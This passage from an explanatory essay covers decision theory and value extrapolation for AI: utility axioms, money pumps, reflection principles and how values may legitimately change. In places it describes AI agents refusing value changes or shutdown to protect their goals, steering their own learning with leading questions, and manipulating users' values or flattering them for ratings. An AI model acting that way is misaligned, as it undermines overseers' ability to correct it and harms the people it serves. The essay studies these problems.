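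The same difficulty arises for machines. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is about designing useful agents that don't interfere with their own shutdown. An agent might be indifferent between pressing its shutdown button and preventing the press if everything afterwards were the same. The paper argues that an agent that respects human preferences would stop being indifferent once the description of the situation included a human's request to shut down.

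### The expected-utility axioms

The next four requirements are the axioms of expected utility theory. They apply to lotteries, which are options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. Let X*p*Z be the lottery that gives X with probability *p* and Z otherwise.

| Axiom | Condition | Someone who violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z | She can't taste one extra lump of sugar, so she is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but she prefers three lumps to one |
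| Completeness | X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X | He can't rank caring for his mother against fighting for his country, and he isn't indifferent |
| Independence | If X ≻ Y, then X*p*Z ≻ Y*p*Z for every *p* above 0 | She prefers $1 million for sure to a 1/2 chance of $3 million, but a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million |
| Continuity | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then X*p*Z ≻ Y ≻ X*q*Z for some *p* and *q* strictly between 0 and 1 | He would accept no risk of death, however small, to get $2 instead of $1 |

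The independence example is the least obvious. The second pair of lotteries is the first pair with a 1/3 chance of getting nothing mixed into each. Gustafsson's gambler changes her mind because the first choice offers her certainty and the second doesn't.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that

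X ≿ Y exactly when *EU*(X) ≥ *EU*(Y), where *EU*(X) = Σ *P*(*o* | X) · *u*(*o*).

The sum adds up the utility of each possible outcome *o*, weighted by its probability in X. No such function fits the gambler's preferences. If getting nothing has utility 0, her first preference requires *u*($1 million) to be more than half of *u*($3 million), and her second requires it to be less than half.

If an agent satisfies the axioms, we can work out her utilities from her choices between lotteries. Suppose we assign $3 million a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between $1 million for sure and a 70% chance of $3 million, then $1 million has a utility of 0.7. This number reflects both how much she cares about the money and how she feels about risk, and it doesn't measure pleasure. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, so multiplying every utility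 by the same positive number or adding the same constant to each doesn't change the preferences they represent. We therefore can't use these utilities to call one outcome twice as good as another, or compare her 0.7 with someone else's.

The function *u* summarises a pattern in the agent's preferences. She need not calculate utilities or have anything like *u* in her head. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of language models, notes that preferences among fixed outcomes, rather than lotteries, determine only the order of the numbers *u* assigns.

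The axioms also do not require an agent's preferences to agree with her meta-preferences. Mary, who wants cake and wishes she did not, can satisfy all four. Her utility function could favour eating cake given her present appetite, but rank an outcome in which she had lost the appetite even higher. Requiring her to endorse her own preferences is a further condition, and it is important for value extrapolation because it rules out wants that the agent herself regards as alien.

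### How to pump money out of a professor

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not show why anyone should satisfy its axioms. Philosophers have looked for a reason in money pumps, which are series of trades that leave an agent worse off by her own standards.

In Gustafsson's example, set in 1955, a professor has contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank is worth $500 to him. But he prefers C to A, because C pays so much more. The dean charges him $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The professor is then $60 poorer and has the contract he started with, and the dean offers him C again.

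He could have avoided the loss by looking ahead. If he knows all three offers are coming, he knows he would accept the last one. Accepting the second would therefore leave him with A after paying $60, while refusing it would leave him with C after paying $20. He prefers C, so he refuses. He has paid $20 for a contract he prefers to his original one, and nobody has exploited him.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) constructs a trap for people who look ahead. In the dean's office, it would work as follows. The dean announces that he will first ask the professor for $20 to settle on contract A immediately. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer to swap A for B at no charge. If the professor refuses that too, the dean will offer to swap A for C, also at no charge.

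The professor reasons backwards from the last offer, where he would take C. If he refused B, he would end up with C, which he likes less than B, so he would take B. If he refused to pay the $20, he would end up with B, and he prefers A to B even after paying $20. So he pays, although he could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson describes a longer version in which the agent pays more than $1 million.

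Gustafsson assumes that the professor can't rationally resolve to refuse every offer, because at each point the professor should consider only the options still open to him, and at the last offer he prefers C. Gustafsson calls this assumption decision-tree separability, and he argues at length against the idea that agents can escape by sticking to a plan. He adds that the professor's own cyclic preferences prevent him from relying on such a plan.

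Gustafsson's argument requires only that someone could meet such a dean, because he assumes that whether a person's preferences are rational can't depend on luck. He also assumes that the professor's preferences stay fixed throughout, so the argument doesn't cover values that change over time.

The pump works only against circles of strict preference, so it fails against the coffee drinker in the table, who is indifferent at two of her three steps. Gustafsson extends it to her by making some of the options slightly worse. If any slight worsening breaks her indifference, her preferences then form a strict circle and the pump works. This argument doesn't assume completeness, but his argument for transitivity in general does. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* he argues that the money pump for transitivity fails if rationality permits incomplete preferences. He also offers a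 money pump for independence, but for continuity he claims only an argument that is almost a money pump.

### The weaker case against incomplete preferences

Suppose Nadia has job offers in Lisbon and Oslo. She would prefer the Lisbon job with a $500 bonus to the same job without it, but she can't rank either version against the Oslo job. She isn't indifferent between the two original offers, because then the bonus would make her prefer Lisbon. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out exactly when tests of this kind reveal incomplete preferences. They conclude that the tests need not reveal any obstacle to rational choice.

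*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists Leonard Savage and Robert Aumann among those who denied that rationality requires completeness. Nadia could choose Oslo because the deadline had arrived, without having come to prefer it, so completeness is not established by its defenders' frequent reply that people do choose in the end. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, object that standard theory classes people like her as irrational and offers them no other guidance, even though incomplete preferences are everywhere in ordinary life.

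The simplest money pump against Nadia takes two trades. She starts with A+. Someone offers her B for it, and since she doesn't prefer A+ to B, she may accept. He then offers her A in exchange for B, and she may accept that too. She now has the Lisbon job without the bonus she could have kept.

This is a much weaker trap than the professor's, because nothing in Nadia's preferences compels her to accept either trade. The exploiter may only get her to exchange Oslo for Lisbon. Nadia can also avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down, a policy the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). After giving up A+ for B, she refuses A because it is worse than A+. The policy never makes her act against a preference, since she had none between A and B.

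Gustafsson objects to rules of this kind. By the time of the second trade A+ is no longer available, and he thinks that letting it affect her choice is like throwing good money after bad. Without such a policy, Nadia is open to a trap that forces her hand. She again starts with A+, and the exploiter announces up to four offers:

1. She can pay $1 to settle on A+ immediately.
2. If she refuses, she can pay $2 to settle on it.
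3. If she refuses again, she can swap A+ for B.
4. If she refuses that too, she can swap A+ for B and pay $1.

A difference of $1 or $2 isn't enough to make Nadia prefer one city to the other, so she might accept or refuse the fourth offer. If she refuses the third offer, she may therefore end up paying $1 for B, which she could have had free, and she can't get anything she prefers to B. Gustafsson argues that she should avoid such risks, so she would accept B at the third offer. At the second offer she would then be choosing between B and paying $2 for A+, and again she might do either. The same precaution leads her to pay $1 at the first offer, although she could have kept A+ for nothing.

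Thornley's policy avoids this trap as well. If Nadia has refused free B, the policy forbids her to pay for it a moment later, so refusing the third offer carries no risk. The same applies to the second offer after she has refused the first. As long as she can trust herself to follow the policy, she can refuse every offer and keep A+. Whether incomplete preferences expose her to a sure loss therefore depends on whether past refusals may affect her present choices. The policy doesn't make her give up anything she wants, so it is hard to call irrational, and anyone who rejects it must be more confident that separability holds than that Nadia's preferences are permissible.

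### A set of utility functions

Theorists who drop completeness usually replace the single utility function with a set of them. The agent prefers X to Y only if X has the higher expected utility on every function in the set. Nadia might have two functions, one reflecting her love of sunshine and old friends, the other her ambition. Suppose there is also a job in Madrid that is tolerable according to both.

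| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon (A) | 10 | 0 |
| Lisbon with bonus (A+) | 11 | 1 |
| Oslo (B) | 0 | 10 |
| Madrid | 4 | 4 |

Both functions rank A+ above A, but they disagree about how B compares with each of them. The table also shows what went wrong in the two-trade pump. Swapping A+ for B makes sense on the second function, and swapping B for A makes sense on the first, but together the swaps replace A+ with A, which is a loss on both. Gustafsson discusses a similar example from Rabinowicz.

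Thornley's policy doesn't prevent every loss of this sort. Suppose Nadia will choose between A+ and B if a coin lands heads, and between A and B if it lands tails. If she plans to take B on heads and A on tails, her expected utility is 5 on each function. If she plans to take A+ on heads and B on tails, it is 5.5 on each. The policy permits the worse plan because on tails she has never turned down A+. To avoid the worse plan, she has to compare whole plans before the toss.

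Critics of incomplete preferences can add that if Nadia can also randomise between plans, every plan that avoids such losses maximises some weighted average of her two functions. The better plan above does so if the first function gets between 45% and 50% of the weight. So within any one decision problem, Nadia behaves like someone with complete preferences if she avoids these losses. But her preferences don't determine the weights, and she need not use the same ones in a later, unrelated problem.

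When a set of functions represents an agent's values, she can prefer a lottery to an option without preferring any of the lottery's outcomes to that option. A fair coin toss between Lisbon and Oslo scores 5 on both functions, so Nadia prefers it to Madrid, although she prefers neither Lisbon nor Oslo to Madrid. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) treats this as a serious problem. Its Negative Dominance axiom allows an agent to prefer one lottery to another only if she prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. The paper proves that this axiom conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options. Someone who gives up completeness may therefore have to give up independence too, or accept preferences like Nadia's for the coin toss.

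For value extrapolation, the choice between one utility function and a set of them matters most when reflection leaves some options unranked. If Nadia still couldn't rank the two cities after learning everything relevant, a single function would represent her as having a preference she doesn't have. A set would describe her correctly, but an AI acting for her would need another rule for cases where the functions rank the options differently.

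### Do these arguments apply to artificial agents?

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) argues that if an agent's decisions are coherent, a consistent utility function can describe them. Someone who pays to trade pizza slices in a circle has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy would have served her strictly better. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* generalises this to any agent whose behaviour fits no consistent preference ordering, which must be following a dominated strategy somewhere. A capable agent would presumably notice such waste and stop. On this argument, people should expect advanced AI systems to behave as if they maximised expected utility.

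Thornley objects that nobody has proved a theorem to that effect. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes the axioms and does not address losses. Money-pump arguments do address losses, but they need substantive assumptions, such as separability, that may not hold for a given machine. Part of this dispute is over what to call a coherence theorem, since *Math for AI safety* (2026) still applies the term to the von Neumann–Morgenstern result and gives that result as one reason to expect utility maximisers. The paper also describes the classical picture's assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious drawback.

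Thornley also distinguishes Gustafsson's claim, that rationality requires agents to satisfy the axioms, from the claim AI researchers want to make, that advanced agents will satisfy them. Gustafsson's assumption that luck is irrelevant helps support only the first claim. A training process may never expose a machine to anything like the dean's offers, and so may not remove the preferences that the dean exploits.

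The philosopher Adam Bales argues against the prediction in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* According to Riley Harris's summary, he denies that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding it means maximising expected utility, and that knowing an agent maximises expected utility would let anyone predict its behaviour. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the last point with an airline passenger who pays for a series of flights and ends up back at home. The airline hasn't exploited her if she wanted the trip. Likewise, an agent that cares about whole histories could value any sequence of actions, so every possible behaviour fits some utility function. The prediction has content only if one also assumes something about what the agent cares about.

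Some recent work treats the axioms as design choices. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for machines that violate both completeness and continuity. Its proposed robot ranks options first by whether they respect a shutdown instruction and only then by how well they accomplish the task, so no success at the task can outweigh disobedience. This violates continuity, which would require the robot to accept some small enough chance of disobedience in exchange for doing the task better.

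The case against cyclic preferences is stronger than the case against incomplete ones. To avoid a loss, an agent with cyclic preferences must commit to a plan that it will later prefer to abandon, whereas an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid one without acting against any preference, although it may have to plan ahead. A designer who requires completeness therefore needs some reason besides the threat of exploitation.

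### Coherent Caligula

None of the axioms restricts what the utility function favours. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer. His preferences are complete and transitive, he knows all the relevant facts, and he approves of his own cruelty, so he passes every test so far, including the one for meta-preferences. Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday.

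Many philosophers conclude that these people are making a mistake that a test for coherence can't reveal. Parfit thought that the nature of agony gives everyone a reason to avoid it, whatever they want. Constructivists can't say this, because they hold that a person's reasons depend on what follows from her own evaluative standpoint.

Christine Korsgaard, following Kant, argues that anyone who values anything must value her own humanity, and must therefore value humanity in others. If she is right, a Caligula who values torturing people has missed an inference and isn't fully coherent. Sharon Street, in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), doubts that any such inference exists. She accepts that a coherent Caligula has reason, from his standpoint, to torture people, though the rest of us have every reason, from ours, to stop him.

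Street also argues that the example seems more absurd than it is because people picture a human tyrant. A real emperor would have attachments and doubts that conflicted with his cruelty, and reflection might strengthen them. A perfectly coherent Caligula would have none, and would be more like a creature from another planet. This makes her view easier to accept about humans, but it is less reassuring about artificial agents, which may not share the human attachments her argument relies on. If Street is right, making such an agent more coherent won't reliably improve its values, because the outcome depends almost entirely on the values it starts with.

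### Why be coherent?

Philosophers disagree about why coherence should matter, even for people with decent values. Niko Kolodny, in *Why Be Rational?* (2005), argues that there may be no reason to be coherent as such. When someone's attitudes conflict, at least one of them usually lacks the support of good reasons, and that lack already counts against it. The professor's three preferences form a cycle, so they can't all be well founded. But the cycle doesn't show which one is at fault, and he could remove it by giving up the most sensible of the three.

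Broome has mostly asked what form the requirements of rationality take. Suppose a woman believes that she ought to visit her father but doesn't intend to. On a narrow reading, rationality requires her to form the intention. Broome favours a wide reading, which forbids only the combination, so she could also comply by giving up the belief. This avoids an awkward result of the narrow reading, which would require a man who believed that he ought to poison his neighbour to intend to do it. Kolodny finds the wide reading too permissive, because a woman who stopped believing that she ought to visit her father merely because she didn't intend to go would be rationalising.

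The Beisbart model resembles the wide reading because when a principle conflicts with a judgment, an agent may revise either one, depending on which revision scores better. Huckleberry Finn shows what can go wrong. He believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he sympathizes with Jim too much to do it. He could become coherent by giving up the belief or by suppressing the sympathy, and a procedure that checked only for coherence would accept either.

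## When does a change of values count as an improvement rather than a distortion?

Most readers would say that Huckleberry Finn improves if he stops believing that he should turn Jim in, and gets worse if he stops sympathising with Jim. An agent deciding whether to let its values change also has to tell improvements from distortions, and it needs some values to do so.

If a machine judges a change of values by its present values, nearly every change looks bad. A machine that wants only paperclips will predict that it would make fewer of them if it wanted stamps instead, so it will refuse to change. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) cites Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper on basic AI drives for the general point that preserving one's values helps to achieve almost any goal. If the machine instead judges by the values it would have afterwards, nearly any change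 looks good as long as the new values are easy to satisfy. It could rewrite itself to want whatever already exists and count that as complete success.

### An agent that is unsure what it values

One solution is to make the agent uncertain which values are correct. In an example that Armstrong borrows from a comedy sketch, an agent gives equal probability to two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which function is correct. If it asks, it will bake the cake or cause the deaths, depending on the answer, so asking has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If it doesn't ask, its best option is to cause the deaths, which has an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

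A designer can easily get this wrong. Suppose the agent scores its future actions by its present, evenly split values. The cake it would bake after hearing "cake" then counts for 0.5, and the three deaths it would cause after hearing "death" count for 1.5. Asking is worth the average of these, which is 1, so the agent prefers not to know. Armstrong avoids this by scoring each possible future *w* by the values that would be correct in that future:

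value of an action = Σ *P*(*w*) · Σ *P*(*u* is correct | *w*) · *u*(*w*),

where *P*(*w*) is the probability of *w* if the agent takes the action, and the inner sum runs over the candidate utility functions *u*.

"Correct" here means whatever the programmers have told the agent to treat as settling the question, such as their own answer. Without such a rule, the agent would have to compare the candidates with one another and with its other judgments, which is again a search for reflective equilibrium.

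### The reflection principle

Armstrong's rule gives the agent's later values authority over its present ones. Philosophers have studied the same kind of deference for beliefs. Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle (1984) requires a person's present confidence in a claim to equal the average of the levels of confidence she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

*P*(*X*) = Σ *P*(*Pᵢ* will be my beliefs) · *Pᵢ*(*X*).

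*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) gives the example of someone who expects to be either 60% or 70% confident tomorrow that it will rain on Saturday, and thinks the two equally likely. She should be 65% confident now. The usual reason is that she will be better informed tomorrow.

The analogue for values requires the value a person now gives an option to equal her expectation of the value she will later give it. Pettigrew describes a view on which this requirement follows from the principle for beliefs. On this view, there is one true utility function and a person's values are her estimates of it, so they change when her beliefs about it change. For example, Effie, who is 20, is indifferent about joining the army and gives it a value of 5. She expects that by 30 she will value it at either 8.2 or 1.8, with equal probability. These average 5, so her present evaluation already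 takes both future ones into account.

Anyone who doubts that there is one true utility function needs another basis for the principle. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) adopt a version of the principle as a requirement of rationality and work out its consequences.

### What refining one's values is worth

Suppose Omar is choosing between nursing, which he values at 10, and teaching, which he values at 8. He could first spend a month thinking about what he wants from work. He is sure that nursing would still be worth 10 to him afterwards, but teaching would turn out to be worth either 14 or 2, with equal probability. The average is 8, which matches his current value for teaching, so he satisfies the principle. If he chooses now, he takes nursing and gets 10. If he reflects first, he will teach if teaching is worth 14 and nurse if it is worth 2, for an expected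 value of 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 = 12.

This is the standard argument for gathering information, applied to values. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence can't lower a rational agent's expected utility, given certain conditions. London and Mohseni prove something different, in which the gain comes from dividing up the option that already looks best. Suppose "nursing" covers hospital work and home visits, and Omar has never distinguished them. Call their values after reflection *u*₁ and *u*₂, and let *q* be the probability that he would end up in a hospital if he simply chose nursing. Their Refinement Reflection Principle requires that

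*U*(nursing) = *E*[*q* · *u*₁ + (1 − *q*) · *u*₂].

They also assume that he thinks *u*₁ and *u*₂ might differ. They prove that the expected value of his best option is then strictly higher after he draws the distinction. The proof relies on the fact that the larger of two unequal numbers exceeds any weighted average that gives both some weight. If *q* is one half and Omar expects one kind of nursing to be worth 14 and the other 6, but doesn't yet know which is which, nursing is worth 10 to him now. After reflection he can pick the better kind and get 14.

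Reflection usually takes time, so London and Mohseni add a stopping rule for cases where each round of refinement has the same cost and a smaller expected gain than the one before. The agent should continue as long as the next round's expected gain is at least equal to its cost. If successive rounds have expected gains of 4, 2 and 1, and each costs 1.5, the agent should stop after two rounds, with an expected net gain of 3.

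Refinement can also remove a conflict between values without settling how much weight each deserves. Someone torn between honesty and compassion may find a way of telling the truth that is also the kindest thing to do. London and Mohseni prove that this has some chance of happening unless the agent is certain that no such option exists. Refinement can resolve conflicts between people too. An arborist and a baker fight over a rare orange until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. In the most favourable version of London and Mohseni's bargaining model, where each party cares only about the part the other doesn't want, both payoffs double.

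The theorem treats the values reached by reflection as the right ones for measuring the gain, and the reflection principle does nothing to establish that they are. Suppose Omar finds a bottle containing one of two pills and can't tell which. One would make him value teaching at 14, and the other would make him value it at 2. The average is still 8, so the calculation again promises him 12. But his present self values teaching at 8 however the pill makes him feel about it. By his present values, taking the pill gives him an even chance of ending up in a job worth 8 instead of 10, so it is worth only 9. (He may already care about enjoying his work, and then a pill that made him love teaching would count for something. But in that case his present values would be judging the pill.)

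The month of thought and the pill differ in how Omar would react to a forecast of their effects. If he learned today that careful thought would lead him to value teaching at 14, he would have reason to value it at 14 now. Learning that a pill would do the same would give him no such reason. London and Mohseni exclude cases like the pill by restricting their model to changes in which an agent specifies more precisely what she already endorses. Their theorem therefore shows why legitimate reflection is worth having, but applying it requires first deciding which reflection is legitimate.

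### Where deference to a later self goes wrong

The reflection principle has well-known counterexamples even for beliefs. In Pettigrew's version, someone has just swallowed magic mushrooms and knows from experience that in ten minutes he will be nearly certain that he is floating in outer space. Under the principle, he should already be nearly certain of it. The same problem arises for values. A father may know that by midnight he will be too tired to care whether his children have brushed their teeth, but that gives him no reason to stop caring at six o'clock.

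An obvious fix is to defer only to later beliefs that are rational and formed by a rational process. Pettigrew calls this the Weak Reflection Principle and tests it on Fernando, who wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity but expects that once he retires he will prefer to give it to his children. If the change comes from ageing rather than from anything he learns, and leaves him with views his evidence doesn't support, the principle allows him to ignore it and commit the money.

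Pettigrew argues that the repair still demands too much. Suppose someone's evidence about a stock-market crash supports any level of confidence between 44% and 47%. Over two hours she drifts from 45% to 46% without learning anything. Every opinion she holds along the way is reasonable. Even if she foresees the drift, she needn't adopt the later opinion now, because it is no better informed. Fernando's partner, Franklin, is in a similar position with his values. He ranks health charities above educational ones and expects to reverse the order by the time he retires. He considers both rankings and the path between them reasonable, but this doesn't oblige him to switch today.

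Pettigrew credits Ray Briggs with identifying a condition under which it is safe to defer to one's future beliefs. If a person is certain that her future beliefs will result from learning something with certainty and updating her present beliefs on it in the standard way, the reflection principle follows from the laws of probability. Finding out what she will believe then amounts to finding out what she will have learned. Changes in belief caused by mushrooms, fatigue or aimless drift don't meet this condition. The condition is also hard to apply to values because, unless there are facts about value, it isn't clear what people learn when they come to care more about education.

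### Agents that steer their own learning

An agent that can predict how its values will change may also be able to influence the change. Suppose the cake-or-death agent has worked out that its programmer will say "cake", but its values stay evenly split until it hears the answer. If it asks, it will bake one cake and get 1. If it doesn't ask, it expects 1.5 from causing three deaths, so it keeps quiet. If cakes were the easier option, it would choose to ask and might give up something for the chance. Armstrong lists subtler methods a capable agent could use, such as asking leading questions, choosing a moment when people are tired, or picking the version of the trolley problem most likely to elicit the answer it wants.

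Armstrong's remedy, which he calls conservation of expected ethics, resembles van Fraassen's reflection principle. Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give each utility function later must equal the probability it gives that function now. An agent that knows the programmer will say "cake" must therefore already value cake.

He then shows that averages aren't enough. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing but only one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. It expects 1.5, because it will make three of the easy thing and has an even chance that this is what matters. Now suppose someone reliable is about to tell it that the harder option is the moral one. It would then make one of the harder thing and get 1, so it would rather not hear this. Yet the average condition holds, because cake and death each keep a probability of one half throughout.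 Armstrong therefore requires the equality to hold conditional on every fact *h*:

*E*[*P*(*u* is correct | *h*, action)] = *P*(*u* is correct | *h*).

The stronger condition also rules out Omar's pill, which satisfies the averaged condition. If the bottle contains the pill that makes him love teaching, swallowing it would change his values in a predictable direction. But Armstrong doesn't know how to build an agent that meets the stronger condition, and suspects it may be too demanding to be useful.

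He offers a cruder design that is indifferent to having its values replaced. When the agent switches from utility function *u* to *v*, the designers adjust its score by a constant:

new score = *v* − *E*(*v* | it switches) + *E*(*u* | it doesn't switch).

Suppose an agent that pursues *u* may be switched to pursuing *v*, and an adjustment compensates it for any difference in expected value. If it expects 10 from carrying on with *u* and 4 from pursuing *v*, the adjustment adds 6 to the value of switching, so it expects 10 either way and has no reason to seek or prevent the switch. It pursues only *u* until the switch and only *v* afterwards. However, it would sacrifice anything its later self will care about for a tiny gain now, and it may have no motive to keep the switching mechanism working. It also accepts only the changes its program allows, so the programmers still have to decide which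 changes to allow.

### When an AI can change the person it serves

An AI that serves a person may be able to change her values as well as its own. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by extending the standard framework for sequential decisions. At each step, the AI's action can change both the world and the person's cognitive state, meaning everything that affects how she evaluates what happens. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, which scores each step, so a person can score the same history differently depending on her cognitive state.

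In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially hates the idea and scores the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100. An AI that maximises the sum of Bob's scores, each given at the time of the exposure, breaks even after two steps and comes out ahead from the third, so it converts him if the period is at least three steps long. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

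Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose evaluations should count.

| Objective | Which values score each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that moment | Rewards the AI for making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Ignores everything she objected to earlier |
| Initial reward | Those she had at the start | Can lock in values she would have outgrown |
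| Natural shifts | Those she would have had at that moment without the AI | Gives up on helping her values improve beyond their natural course |
| Constrained real-time | Those of the moment, but the AI must leave their natural course unchanged | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic | Those of the moment, and the AI looks only one step ahead | Still rewards quick influence, such as clickbait |
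| Privileged | One set that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have, each of which must rate the AI's behaviour at least as good as inaction | May allow only inaction |

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" concludes that each of the eight alignment objectives it compares either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be of much use. In one of its examples, an AI could turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. ParetoUD, an objective the paper proposes, forbids this, but it would also forbid the AI to help Bob recover once he was converted, because the conspiracy theorist would object. The paper places coherent extrapolated volition among the privileged objectives, since it evaluates everything by one idealised set of values.

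Even if an AI serves only one chosen set of values, it may still change them. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life. An AI that serves his initial values pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one even after he comes to hate it.

Training language models on human ratings resembles the final-reward objective, because people rate a response after reading it. Carroll and colleagues suggest this may help explain why models flatter users or hide information from them, as both can improve the rating.

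They also make the more basic point that the verdict on an example can depend on details the mathematics leaves out. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with physiotherapy exercises that Bob dreads and later values, the numbers would stay the same, but most people would welcome the change. A formula based only on Bob's scores before and after therefore can't show whether the AI helped or harmed him.

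### Can later approval settle the matter?

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, and try to set limits on how. Their AI seeks to increase a person's well-being over a whole history, subject to five constraints. One of these, reflective endorsement, limits how dissatisfied the person's final self may be with what happened. On its own, this constraint would allow Bob's conversion, because by the end he approves of it.

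The other four constraints are meant to catch such cases. Epistemic integrity forbids the AI to increase a person's expected error in the factual beliefs that shape their preferences, so it would protect Bob if the conspiracy theories were false. A careful manipulator is harder to catch. Suppose a companion app gradually leads Lena to drop her friends by making accurate remarks about their faults and praising her whenever she cancels a plan, and she ends up glad they are gone.

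Lena endorses the outcome, and her factual beliefs may be no less accurate than before. A third constraint, inner coherence, limits conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. The app might satisfy this too, because Lena no longer feels torn between her friends and her evenings with it. The fourth constraint requires the AI to preserve a person's future options when it is unsure what she wants. Losing all her friends narrows Lena's options, but the more completely the app has won her over, the more certain it can be of what she wants, and the less this constraint limits it.

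The remaining approach, bounded influence, limits how far and how fast a person's preferences may move from where they would have been under some baseline policy. Tight enough limits would stop the app, but they would also stop an inspiring teacher, because they depend on the size of a change and not its quality. The gap is added up at every step, so even a small lasting change eventually uses up any fixed allowance, and a lesson learned early uses more of it than the same lesson learned late. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the baseline could be a human tutor. This allows teaching, but only by assuming that the tutor's influence is acceptable. They acknowledge that limiting influence is the wrong response where a person's existing path involves addiction or discrimination, and that their framework can't be used to identify which changes are improvements without further moral commitments.

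### Giving every self a vote

Pettigrew proposes combining a person's earlier and later values rather than choosing between them. Under his Aggregate Utility Solution, she decides using a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. He introduces the problem with Aneri, who has been offered jobs as a conservation officer and a police officer. She values self-direction, which police work would give her little of. But police work would gradually make her value conformity more, and she would then be slightly more satisfied than she would ever be in conservation.

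Suppose a woman is choosing between conservation and police work. Conservation is worth 7 to her now and would stay at 7 if she chose it. Police work is worth 3 to her now but would be worth 7.5 after her values had changed. If she judges each life only by the values she would have while living it, she should join the police. Pettigrew objects that this rule would require people to accept any transformation, however radical, if it left them better satisfied. If she gives her present and future selves equal weight, police work scores (3 + 7.5)/2 = 5.25, which is less than 7, so she chooses conservation. She would join the police only if her future self had more than eight-ninths of the weight.

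Averaging avoids both extremes from the start of this section, since Aneri's present values limit the change but can't block it outright. It requires a common scale for different selves, which is a problem because the zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary. It also doesn't protect her against manipulation. If an AI could make her future self value police work at 50, that value would outweigh her present reluctance under equal weights. To prevent this, the weights would have to discount selves that arose in the wrong way, which requires already knowing how to tell improvement from distortion.

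### What a test would have to examine

To judge whether a change of values is legitimate, we have to know how it came about, because comparing the values before and after isn't enough to distinguish a change caused by conspiracy theories from one caused by physiotherapy. Learning facts and noticing inconsistencies are the clearest good causes. Drugs and exhaustion are usually bad ones, because they would produce the same change whether or not there was any reason for it.

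The earlier self must also approve of the change, or any manipulation thorough enough to win the later self's approval will count as an improvement. It works better to ask the earlier self to approve the kind of process than the new values themselves, because a bigot could reject any values less bigoted than his own. A person can agree to hear the other side without knowing what he will conclude. Pettigrew's character Giang values only seriousness but would like to value frivolity a little more, so he plans to spend time with a friend who has the balance right. He knows what the process is and wants it to work.

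This condition can fail too, because a cult member may sincerely approve of obeying the leader as a way of forming his values. Appealing to his meta-preferences won't necessarily help, since they may have changed along with everything else. Pettigrew adds that when someone's values conflict with her preferences about which values to have, she could restore coherence by revising either, and he sees no principled reason for favoring the higher-order preferences. Someone therefore has to judge that open argument is a better guide than obedience, and none of the formal models provides a basis for that judgment.

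Lena's case suggests a condition on whoever causes the change. The app told her the truth, but it chose which truths to tell based on their effect on her. Armstrong requires that an agent gain nothing by steering its own learning. The natural counterpart here is that an AI should gain nothing from the direction in which a person's values move. A designer could check for this without knowing which values are right, but would need to understand what the AI's training rewards. Meeting this condition wouldn't be sufficient, since an AI with nothing to gain could still do damage by accident.

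Finally, the test needs a separate category for changes that are neither improvements nor distortions. Franklin's values are reasonable both before and after the shift from health to education, and the same might be true of Aneri's if she joined the police. People often change in these ways and need no justification for it, but an AI that deliberately caused such a change would need some, because the new values would be no better than the old ones.

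## Can the values to be extrapolated be inferred from behaviour?

Extrapolation improves on the values a person has now, so someone first has to find out what those are. An AI that watches her for long enough may learn to predict her decisions, but no amount of watching will let it separate her values from her beliefs and mistakes without assumptions about how her behaviour relates to her values.

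### Dana and the cake

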